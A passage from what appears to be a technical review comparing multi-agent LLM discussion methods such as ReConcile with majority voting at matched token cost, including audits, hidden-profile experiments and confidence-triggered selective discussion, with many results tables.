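Roundtable Policy did about as well as the best rival on the science questions at roughly a third of the cost. Averaged over the nine kinds of science question, it scored 82.9, GPT-4o alone 80.0 and the majority vote 77.1. The vote was at a disadvantage because short written answers and research proposals are hard to tally as votes. On biology, where all the models did poorly, Roundtable Policy scored lower than eight of the nine models did alone.

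The record of practice grades needs to be long enough to be accurate. With only one round, the merged answers were worse than the average model's. This shows that the merging model uses the table, but not how much a good table adds, since the paper's ablations never remove it entirely. Language models graded both the practice answers and the final ones, so the method may partly have learned what such graders score highly. When Yao and colleagues had four other small models regrade the results, Roundtable Policy still came first on the questions with all four, but on the proposals two of them placed it second to Mixture-of-Agents.

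### Several models or several samples of one

A user who can make nine calls can ask one model the question nine times or ask three models three times each. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* that mixing models often gives worse results. They compared the two options using three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, of which Qwen2.5 was the best.

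They also propose a better way to settle a vote with no clear majority. Each model reads every finished response and computes how probable it finds the text. The score of response Yⱼ to question x is the average over all N models,

Score(Yⱼ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ log Pᵢ(Yⱼ | x)

where each log-probability is an average per token, so that long responses aren't penalised. Because every model scores every response, a model that is confident about everything favours no response in particular. This requires access to token probabilities and N² scoring passes, but the models don't have to write anything new.

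| Test | Qwen2.5 only | Mixed, random tie-break | Mixed, scored tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, nine calls | 82.6% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| ARC (school science), three calls | 85.9% | 83.9% | 89.0% |

With random tie-breaks, the mixed team lost both comparisons. Breaking ties by score put it ahead on ARC, where three answers often have no majority, but barely helped on GSM8K, where nine answers usually have one. The mixed team overtook Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, reaching 84.9%, only when the models used their nine calls for a discussion and broke ties by score.

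Agrawal and colleagues apply the score only to unclear votes because they think different models are very unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. But Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong option, which makes this doubtful. On GSM8K, at least one of the mixed team's nine answers was right on 89.5% of the questions, compared with 92.7% for nine samples of Qwen2.5, so even a perfect selection rule would have done better with Qwen2.5 alone.

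## Deciding between a vote and a discussion at equal cost

Whether a discussion looks worthwhile depends heavily on the baseline. Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small open model, first Qwen2.5-7B and then Llama3.1-8B, discuss questions from seven benchmarks. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and the team was right 71.5% of the time after two rounds of discussion. But a plain vote over the five independent answers the copies gave in round 0, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. The discussion took ten more calls per question and lowered accuracy by about three points.

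In *PACE*, a proposed standard for such comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) argues that the right baseline depends on the claim. To show that discussion helps, researchers have to beat a baseline that uses at least as many resources, but a claim that it doesn't help requires only a baseline that does as well with the same resources or fewer. The vote in Choi and colleagues' test uses no more resources than the discussion, because its five calls are part of the discussion. ReConcile's 4.7-point gain over its round 0 vote doesn't settle whether discussion helps, because the vote used fewer calls.

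### Converting a discussion into independent answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for k, the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as one discussion, including the tokens that the agents read:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, including round 0, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in an independent call. For example, a call with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer has r = 0.6. The first term counts the calls, since each agent writes once per round. The second term counts the reading, since each agent reads K − 1 answers in every round after round 0, and reading each answer takes a fraction r of the tokens in an independent call.

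For three agents and three rounds (round 0 and two rounds of discussion), k = 9 + 12r. If r = 0.6, k is 16.2, so a fair vote gets about sixteen answers instead of nine. k is close to 9 when the question is long and the answers are short, and close to 21 when the question is short and the answers are long.

ReConcile costs a little more because each agent's prompt also includes its own previous answer. The reading term becomes (T − 1)K²r, so the total is 9 + 18r, or about 20 answers at r = 0.6. If the agents reread all earlier rounds instead of only the latest, the total is 9 + 27r, or about 25 answers.

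Measured token use is in this range. When Parulekar and colleagues ran ReConcile with twelve calls per question, it used 2.1 times as many tokens as a vote over twelve answers, enough for a vote over about 25. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a nine-call discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens as a nine-sample vote, enough for about 31 samples. That is more than the basic formula allows, because the transcript in the prompts grew each round. The discussion also took 1.6 times as long as the vote.

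The formula suggests a two-step test of a discussion on labelled questions. The user first runs the discussion, saves the round 0 answers and computes their vote, which needs no extra calls. The user needs to collect k independent answers and compare again only if the discussion does better than this vote.

### Copies of one model

Choi and colleagues tried three ways for the agents to communicate, each for two, three and five rounds. These are the average accuracies over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

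| Model | One answer | Best of nine discussions | Vote in round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The vote won with both models, even though picking the best of nine versions after the fact favours discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, though, the vote's lead depends on one benchmark of arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion 76%. Without that benchmark, the vote averages 73.2% and the discussion 73.4%. With Llama3.1-8B, the vote still leads by 2.3 points.

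Longer discussions tended to do worse. When every Qwen2.5-7B agent read all the others' answers, the average score fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. The worst method was letting one agent collect the responses and write the update. With both models, it scored lower than a single answer.

Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the best discussion 94.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, both scored 86.7%. A single answer from this model scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 87.1% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the program couldn't extract some of the larger model's answers. If so, much of the gain from five answers came from having others to use when one was unreadable, which helps both a vote and a discussion.

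Discussion beat voting by 84.2% to 82.4% on one set of medical exam questions when Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist. With a similar set of roles on GSM8K, voting scored 93.7%, higher than the best discussion at 89.0%.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* gave both methods the same number of calls. It compared three copies of a model in a three-round discussion with nine independent samples of the same model, and repeated this for 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions per task.

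| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The two methods were level on three tasks, and voting scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three harder tasks, but voting did at least as well with far fewer tokens.

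At first the discussions seemed to do worse than this because of a technical fault. A server limits how much text a model can process at once, and five models that reason at length exceeded that limit as the transcript grew. They returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In some seven-agent discussions with Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the final answers were empty. Over 276 comparisons, discussion first trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but by only 0.06 after the authors reran the affected discussions with a larger limit. On their hardest questions, discussion seemed to be ahead only because a length limit had cut off the vote's answers. Any comparison that involves long reasoning should report how many answers were empty or cut off.

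Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched tokens as well as calls. Five copies of Llama3.1-8B discussed 250 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds. They scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over sixteen samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 points in the discussion's, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from discussion but not a small one. A vote over the five initial (round 0) answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the discussion and scored 0.8 points lower, again well within the noise. It would also have produced far fewer unanimous wrong answers.

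### Revising alone

In a discussion, each agent gets a second attempt and also reads other agents' answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these two effects in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a model answered independently, then revised their answers twice before a vote. In the discussion version, each copy read the other nine copies' answers before revising. In the second version, each copy saw only its own previous answer, and in the third, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

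They tested three small models on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones, and on difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Accuracies are in percent:

| Benchmark and model | Discussion | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
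| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Discussion scored lower than revising alone in every row. Most rows cover only 100 questions, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but Ministral's drop on GSM-Hard is far too large for that.

The choice of baseline matters here too. A single answer from Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard. A paper that compared discussion only with this baseline could have reported that discussion more than doubled accuracy, even though reading about unrelated problems also more than doubled it.

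The setup may have put discussion at a disadvantage, though. Each agent saw at most about 140 tokens of another agent's reasoning, and on GSM-Hard it could write no more than 350 tokens per turn. An argument that breaks off in the middle is difficult to check. ReConcile's agents read full explanations, so the test applies to ReConcile less well than it first appears.

The discussions used from two to more than three times as many tokens as revising alone, and for two of the models nearly all of the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B generated about 2,400 tokens per problem in the discussion and 2,300 alone, but its input was 15,800 tokens in the discussion and 3,100 alone. Commercial providers usually charge less for input than for output. If input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, the discussion costs 2.1 times as much as revising alone, compared with 3.4 times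 if both cost the same.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also had a single copy check its own work with ten times the usual output allowance. For Qwen2.5-7B on the hard MMLU questions, this beat the ten-copy discussion by 6 points.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including Choi and colleagues', to see how often the choice of baseline changes whether the multi-agent system wins. Many of the configurations are discussions, but others give agents separate roles or use a program to design the team. For 318 comparisons, the studies reported both a single answer and a vote over samples. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the vote.

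Only 15 of those 53 gains were clearly larger than chance, so in most of these cases there was no good evidence of a real gain for the vote to cancel.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorted all 516 configurations using the rule about resources. In 356 of them, a baseline did at least as well as the multi-agent system while using no more resources. In 51, the multi-agent system beat a baseline that used at least as many resources, and in the other 109 the published figures were insufficient to decide. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points below votes over samples and 1.2 points below baselines that had the same limit on some resource, such as reasoning tokens. These two averages come from different studies, so the smaller gap doesn't show that matching resources helps discussion.

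The audit is not a fair sample of the literature. Six of the nine studies were designed to test whether multi-agent systems work, and one of them, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The average gap to votes and resource-matched baselines is 4.2 points with this study and 2.9 without it.

There were some exceptions. With Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Wunderlich and colleagues reported 70.0% accuracy for discussion and 71.4% for Mixture-of-Agents, compared with 68.7% for a ten-sample vote. They matched the compute only roughly, by reading it off graphs.

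Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, the multi-agent systems were 7.7 points ahead, but with 500 or more they were 1.2 to 3.5 points behind. Splitting the work among several agents may therefore help when a tight limit stops a single agent from finishing its reasoning.

### Teams of different models

Most of these results come from copies of one model, and ReConcile's main claim is that models gain more from discussion when they differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues, who also argue for mixing models, first tested same-model discussion by running five methods with each of four models on nine benchmarks. No method was significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations.

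This comparison was somewhat unfair to two of the methods, including the one from Du and colleagues, because their prompts lacked the baseline's instruction to reason step by step. Adding it improved both methods.

Zhang and colleagues then had a program pick either GPT-4o-mini or Llama3.1-70B at random each time an agent had to write something. With Du and colleagues' method, the average over the nine benchmarks was 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone, 69.9% for Llama alone and 76.7% for the mixture. The paper reports this as a 6.4% gain, which is relative to the average of the two models. Compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, the mixture gained 2.4 points. A second method gained about as much over its better single model, a third gained 0.3 points and a fourth lost 1.7.

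Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the table of mixed results has no self-consistency baseline. Another table in the same paper does give self-consistency scores for GPT-4o-mini on seven of the nine benchmarks. Self-consistency beat the best mixed method on five of the seven and averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the mixed method. So discussion between two models did about as well as a vote over samples from the better one.

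A mixed vote over both models would have been the most informative baseline. The mixture gained mainly on questions that only one of the two same-model teams had answered correctly, and a mixed vote can gain on those questions too.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* makes this comparison for 80 teams of three different models, testing a three-round discussion against a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. The discussions averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the difference was 0.93 points. Discussion won in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task.

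In larger teams, with five agents drawn from four different models, the gap between discussion and voting was too small to distinguish from zero. Discussion won significantly only once with such teams, by 2.8 points on MMLU, when two of the five agents used the weakest model. One win among this many comparisons could be luck, but it could also mean that discussion helps a weak majority adopt the answers of stronger agents.

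Mixing models helped even without discussion. In 19 combinations, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points after discussion. The average gain over the best member in those combinations was 13.5 points with discussion and 16.4 with a vote among the same models.

### ReConcile on newer models

Parulekar and colleagues tested ReConcile itself in 2026, with four small open models: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4. Both methods made twelve calls per question. The scores, in percent, are averages over three runs:

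| Benchmark | Mixed vote | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|
| SARA (tax law) | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| MedBullets (clinical cases) | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| MuSR, object placements | 52.0 | 46.5 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| All 1,619 questions | 69.0 | 69.5 |

ReConcile's overall lead of half a point is within the noise. If the two methods differed on 13% of the questions, which is how often ReConcile differed from Parulekar and colleagues' own method, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.9 points for one run.

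The individual benchmarks differ much more. ReConcile was almost five points better on clinical cases and more than five points worse on object placements, which require working out where a character in a story would look for something. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that the agents converged on a shared error there. Users with clinical questions and users with questions about stories could reasonably make opposite choices, so an overall average is a poor guide for either group.

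The vote also used fewer than half as many tokens as the discussion. Thirteen more answers would have evened out the token use, but they might not have changed much, since votes improve slowly once they include a dozen answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, the vote's lead over discussion grew from 1.5 points with 16 samples to 2.6 with 24, a change that could easily be noise.

This still does not test the full ReConcile procedure, because Parulekar and colleagues left out the convincing samples, which added 4.5 points in the original ablation. None of the equal-budget tests in this section included them.

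### When the agents have different evidence

In all of these tests, every agent receives the same question. A message from one copy of a model then depends only on the question, the model and the random choice of tokens, so it can't contain evidence about the right answer that the other copies lacked. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

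if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

Y is the right answer, S is the input that all agents share, Xᵢ is the input that only agent i receives, and H is the discussion transcript. If the private inputs Xᵢ add no information about Y beyond what S contains, an ideal reasoner who has read S learns nothing more about Y by reading H.

Language models are not ideal reasoners. In the keystroke question, an agent that forgot the two-digit numbers can notice its mistake by reading a chain of reasoning that counts them, even though the question already contained everything it needed. The message gives the agent the result of a computation it failed to do. Generating independent answers also uses computation, so the theorem doesn't predict which method will do better.

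The theorem is also less restrictive for mixed teams because different models have learned different facts, which work like private evidence. In the Mount Fuji example, only agent A had learned the average depth of the Sea of Japan. A vote can count A's answer but can't pass that figure to the other agents. This may be the best theoretical argument for ReConcile, although the 80 mixed teams gained nothing from it at equal cost.

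When each agent has private evidence, voting can do no better than chance. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one toss doesn't help, so each agent can only guess, and the vote is right half the time. If the agents share their tosses, all of them can answer correctly.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a harder version of this, known as a hidden profile, which psychologists developed to study human groups. Five copies of Llama3.1-8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one strongly enough to outweigh the first four, but each copy saw only two of those six.

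| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Vote, five calls | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote, thirty calls | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Discussion | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Discussion with messages from other problems | 24.8 | 34,819 |

The vote got worse with more calls because every agent's evidence pointed to the wrong candidate. Discussion beat the thirty-call vote by 17 points at almost the same cost, by far its largest win in these tests, but it still scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

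The agents failed mainly because they didn't share what they knew. All five mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of the problems. When all five had named the wrong candidate, an agent switched in the next round only 4.4% of the time. When it received messages from other problems instead, it switched 63% of the time. Those messages contained no useful evidence, but they broke up the agreement on the wrong candidate, which brought accuracy back to about chance.

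DeepSeek-R1-14B, a reasoning model, did even worse. In a small trial of 50 problems, it solved every problem when all the evidence was in one prompt and none when the evidence was split among agents. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning, which left little for the other agents to read.

If all the evidence fits into one prompt, it should go there. Discussion makes more sense when the evidence can't be combined, for example because it is confidential or too long. In that case, the prompt should probably require each agent to list its evidence before arguing for an answer.

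Tools can also provide new information. AgentVerse, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, lets its agents run the programs they write. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 85.6% of the problems on a programming benchmark, compared with 78.1% for a single answer. But a single agent could run its programs too, so a fair comparison would give both the same tools.

### Stronger models

Most of the controlled tests used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* uses such models deliberately, because frontier models get almost everything right on these benchmarks, which leaves little for either method to improve.

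The audit has the broadest evidence on larger models. Compared with votes over samples or baselines with matched resources, multi-agent systems scored 9.0 points lower with models of up to 14 billion parameters, 3.2 points lower with larger open models and 3.4 points lower with commercial ones. Discussion and related methods seem to hurt less with better models, but on average they still don't help. The commercial group includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini. Many of the group's results also come from role-based teams or automatically designed systems, which differ a lot from ReConcile.

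Stronger models could change the result in either direction. They should be better at checking one another's arguments, so a correct minority might persuade the others more often. But they also reason at length and check their own work before they answer, which may leave less for another agent to correct. Strong models also tend to make the same errors. A test would give several current models questions that each often gets wrong, and compare their discussion with a mixed vote that uses at least as many tokens.

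## Choosing which questions to discuss

Discussion does about as well as voting on average partly because it corrects some of the vote's errors but makes a similar number of right answers wrong. Selective discussion aims to discuss only the questions where discussion corrects the vote, which would be more accurate than either method and use less compute than discussing every question. The agents first answer independently, and a rule based on those answers, or on the models' confidence in them, determines whether a discussion follows. A rule based on disagreement has to use these initial answers (round 0), because *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of discussion removes almost all disagreement.

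### Stopping when the agents agree

ReConcile has the simplest rule for choosing questions, which is to stop if the models all agree in round 0. The rule needs no labelled questions or token probabilities. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The models gave the same answer to 80% of MMLU questions, and 92% of these answers were right. Making the models also discuss the questions they agreed on doubled token use, from 1,977 to 3,951 per question, and raised accuracy by only 0.06 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the extra discussion lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, or five questions.

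If agents discuss only the questions they disagree on, they can't correct an error they all share. In Liu and colleagues' test, the two models agreed on a wrong answer to about 6% of the MMLU questions. The whole procedure got 13.7% wrong, so nearly half of its errors were final before any discussion. But discussing those questions hardly helped, so skipping them lowered accuracy very little.

If the two models disagree, they discuss the question, and if they still can't agree, more agents vote. Going straight to the larger vote lowered accuracy on MMLU from 86.3% to 83.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, going straight to the vote got only one more question right.

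Some problems need a different test of agreement. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) has two models write programs for optimisation problems and starts a discussion if the programs return different values or one fails to run.

### What a perfect selector could gain

For each question, the vote can be right or wrong, and so can the discussion. A hypothetical set of 100 questions might divide like this:

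| | Discussion right | Discussion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 60 | 10 |
| Vote wrong | 12 | 18 |

The vote scores 70 and the discussion 72. Both are right on 60 questions, only the vote is right on 10, and only the discussion is right on 12. A perfect selector would use whichever method is right, if either is, so it would score 60 + 10 + 12 = 82 and need to discuss only 12 questions. It would beat the better method by 10 points. In general, this lead equals the number of questions that only the vote gets right or the number that only discussion gets right, whichever is smaller. If discussion never changed a right answer to a wrong one, a selector could save money but couldn't score higher than discussing every question.

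A real selector makes mistakes. Suppose it picks 30 questions for discussion, including 8 of the 12 that discussion corrects and 3 of the 10 that discussion spoils. The score is then 70 + 8 − 3 = 75, which recovers 3 of the 10 available points.

A real selector cannot achieve all of the perfect selector's lead, because both methods are partly random. If the vote and the discussion each have an independent 50% chance of being right on a question, at least one of them is right 75% of the time. The perfect selector would then score 25 percentage points higher than either method alone, but a real selector could not predict from the question which method will succeed. Choosing perfectly between two runs of the same vote would produce a similar gain.

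### What disagreement predicts

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi measured how much of this gap can be recovered with signals that take little compute, in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (May 2026). They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Their main test was 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining two to four facts from passages in the prompt. They compared a vote over three answers with a discussion in which two copies of the model argued for three rounds and another call gave the verdict.

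The vote and the discussion could each generate up to 960 tokens per question, but they did not use equal amounts. With Llama, the vote typically generated 26 tokens and the discussion 518. The model also had to reread the passages on every call, so the discussion cost about 2.4 times as much as the vote.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 40.3% | 49.0% |
| Discussion | 43.7% | 47.0% |
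| Discussion only if all three answers differ | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Perfect selector | 56.0% | 58.0% |

A perfect selector, which always makes the right choice between voting and discussion on each question, scored 12.3 points higher than the better of the two methods with Llama and 9.0 points higher with Ministral. When it could also choose a single answer, its lead was about 14 points with both models. The best simple rule was to discuss only when all three answers differed. It gained 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, which is 11% of the 12.3-point gap and 19% of the 9.0-point gap. These gains are small enough to be due to chance.

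Sorting Llama's questions by how the three answers divided helps explain why the rule recovered so little:

| Answers in the vote | Questions | Vote right | Discussion corrected | Discussion spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two to one | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

When all the answers differed, discussion turned only two right answers into wrong ones. But of the 47 questions that discussion corrected, 31 had a majority in the vote, and 17 of those were unanimous, although the abstract describes all 31 as unanimous. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement predicts which questions are safe to discuss, but not which ones need discussion.

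Discussion corrected 28% of the wrong votes when the answers were unanimous, 25% when they split two to one and 26% when all three differed. Disagreement was therefore a sign that the vote was probably wrong, but it barely helped predict whether discussion could correct it. Discussion seems to have been safe on the three-way splits mainly because few of those votes were right to begin with. It was less safe with Ministral, correcting 14 of these votes and spoiling 9.

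The 17 unanimous errors that discussion corrected may overstate what ReConcile misses by stopping early. The discussion in this study began with new answers, and some of those could have been correct by chance before the models discussed anything. ReConcile's agents would start from the wrong answer they had all just given.

Hu and colleagues also asked Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, and then whether to keep or change the answer. Llama changed its answer on all 127 unanimous questions, including the 66 it had got right, so its response could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also trained classifiers on the vote and the length of the question and passages, but these did no better than the simple rule, perhaps because 300 questions were too few to train on.

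### Triggers based on confidence

A confidence trigger can save even more model calls, because it may need only one answer. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DOWN, in which one agent answers first and the program averages the probabilities of the tokens in its response. If the average is above a threshold, that answer is final. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and all three revise after reading the others' responses and confidences. A question therefore takes either one call or six, not counting the optional judge. When token probabilities aren't available, DOWN uses the model's stated confidence, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

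DOWN saves calls. With Llama-3.3-70B on 229 StrategyQA questions, it averaged 1.07 calls per question and scored 82.5%, compared with 80.3% both for a single call and for discussing every question. Each discussion adds five calls, so DOWN discussed only about three questions, yet it got five more right than the single call. At least two of those five must have another cause, such as a difference in the first prompt.

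With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, DOWN got 163 questions right, while never discussing and always discussing each got 162. For this model, the trigger's main benefit was avoiding discussions that did not improve accuracy overall.

There is better evidence that discussion helps more when confidence is low. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) had models classify how parts of an argument relate to each other. Discussing every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. When the first model strongly preferred one label, discussion changed 49 predictions, 62% of them for the worse. When its preference was weak, discussion had a clear net benefit. Using discussion only when confidence was low limited it to 14% of cases.

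Averaging confidence over all the tokens can hide one doubtful step. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, instead use the least certain token in the final answer. Answers in their most confident group were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% in the least confident group. Confident errors never trigger a discussion, which Yoa and colleagues accept because their agents are copies of one model and tend to agree with one another's confident mistakes.

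Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, train a small classifier to make the decision. The first agent has to answer, argue for an alternative and state its confidence in both. The classifier then uses 41 features of the question and response, such as hedging words, to decide whether to start a discussion. Fan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without discussion on every question, so their results can be compared with a perfect selector that chooses between a single answer and a discussion:

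| Benchmark | Single answer | Discussion | Classifier | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 90.4% |

On GSM8K, the classifier recovered 60% of the gap between discussion and the perfect selector. On the other two benchmarks it recovered almost none of the gap, though it matched discussion's accuracy with less than a third of the tokens. The GSM8K result may be unusual. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.4% with a single answer in Yoa and colleagues' test on reworded GSM8K problems, so Fan and colleagues' figure of 71.3% is surprisingly low. Their experiment limited responses to 512 tokens, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise unfinished ones.

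Their training labels also record only whether the first answer was right, not whether discussion would correct it. The classifier may learn to detect errors without learning which ones discussion can correct. Hu and colleagues found the same limitation with disagreement.

### Selecting messages instead of questions

In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents discuss every question but select what each agent reads. Their method, conditional progressive pruning, trains a small model to decide which of the previous round's responses to put in an agent's prompt before each revision. The model considers the responses one at a time, so each decision can depend on those already selected. The training rewards choices that lead an agent from a wrong answer to a right one and penalises the reverse.

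The team consists of Grok-4.1 in its non-reasoning version, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-small-3.2. They answer independently and then revise twice. Ye and colleagues report that this is the first discussion method to beat both single models and votes on all their benchmarks at the same cost:

| Method | MATH, hardest level | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one call | 48.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
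| Best vote | 64.0% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Discussion with all messages | 65.7% | 67.5% | 63.7% |
| Discussion with selected messages | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.3% |

The budget matching is mostly fair to voting. Ye and colleagues adjusted for cost differences between models instead of only counting tokens. They added answers to the mixed vote until it cost about as much as the full discussion, which took twelve answers instead of nine. They then reported the result for whichever number of answers scored best on the test questions, which favors voting.

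The results support discussion less conclusively than the title suggests. The method leads the best vote by 4.2, 5.3 and 0.2 points, but each benchmark has only 100 test questions, so the standard error of each lead is almost five points by the approximation used for ReConcile's leads. On MMLU-Pro, the method kept an average of 17.5 of 18 messages per question, so it's hard to attribute its 2.7-point improvement over the full discussion to pruning. It also costs 98% to 99% as much as the full discussion.

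The vote also used no labelled questions, while pruning used 250 per benchmark for training and validation, or 148 for GPQA-Diamond. The same labels could have been used to weight each model's vote by its accuracy. That might have mattered on GPQA-Diamond, where Grok scored at least 12 points higher than the other two models and the mixed vote got worse as it grew from five answers to twelve.

When Grok-4.1 became unavailable, Ye and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with Grok-4.3. Pruning scored 65.2%, the mixed vote 62.5% and the full discussion 62.2%. Pruning still scored highest, but the full discussion no longer had its small lead over the mixed vote.

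### Setting the threshold

A higher confidence threshold starts more discussions, but it may not change accuracy much. As Yoa and colleagues raised their threshold with GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500, the share of questions discussed rose from 21% to 43% and token use rose from about 1,800 to 3,100 per question, while accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 75.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, Eo and colleagues found that raising DOWN's threshold by 0.1 gained one right answer for about 229 extra calls.

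A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, because models differ in how much probability they give their tokens. Eo and colleagues use a formula that rewards both accuracy and skipped discussions to choose a threshold of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Fan and colleagues object that this requires labelled questions from the benchmark itself. At a fixed threshold of 0.8, DOWN scored 79.2% on MedQA, about halfway between the scores for giving a single answer and for discussing every question.

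To choose a threshold, a user can run both the vote and the discussion on a labelled set and save the results, along with the confidence or disagreement in round 0. For each possible threshold, the user then counts the wrong votes that discussion would fix, c, and the correct votes it would spoil, s. The net gain is c − s, and its standard error is roughly √(c + s). In Hu and colleagues' data, the gain when all three answers differed was 14 questions for Llama (standard error 4.2) and 5 for Ministral (standard error 4.8), so only Llama's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain.

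Small gains take a lot of labelled data to confirm. If discussion corrects 10% of the votes in the triggered group and spoils 7%, the net gain reaches two standard errors only after about 750 triggered questions. If the rule triggers on a quarter of all questions, that takes about 3,000 labelled questions, plus a held-out set to test the chosen threshold. A user with only a few hundred could start from ReConcile's rule and check the questions on which the agents disagree. If discussion corrects about as many of these votes as it spoils, the round 0 vote does just as well.

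## How models change one another's answers

Whether a discussion corrects more answers than it spoils depends on how agents respond to one another. Two simple mathematical models show when discussion raises accuracy, and experiments show how closely real language models behave like the agents in those mathematical models.

### Counting the other agents' answers

Choi and colleagues model an agent as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and the agent picks its response at random in proportion to these beliefs. In each round, it reads the team's latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's count for each agent that gave that answer.

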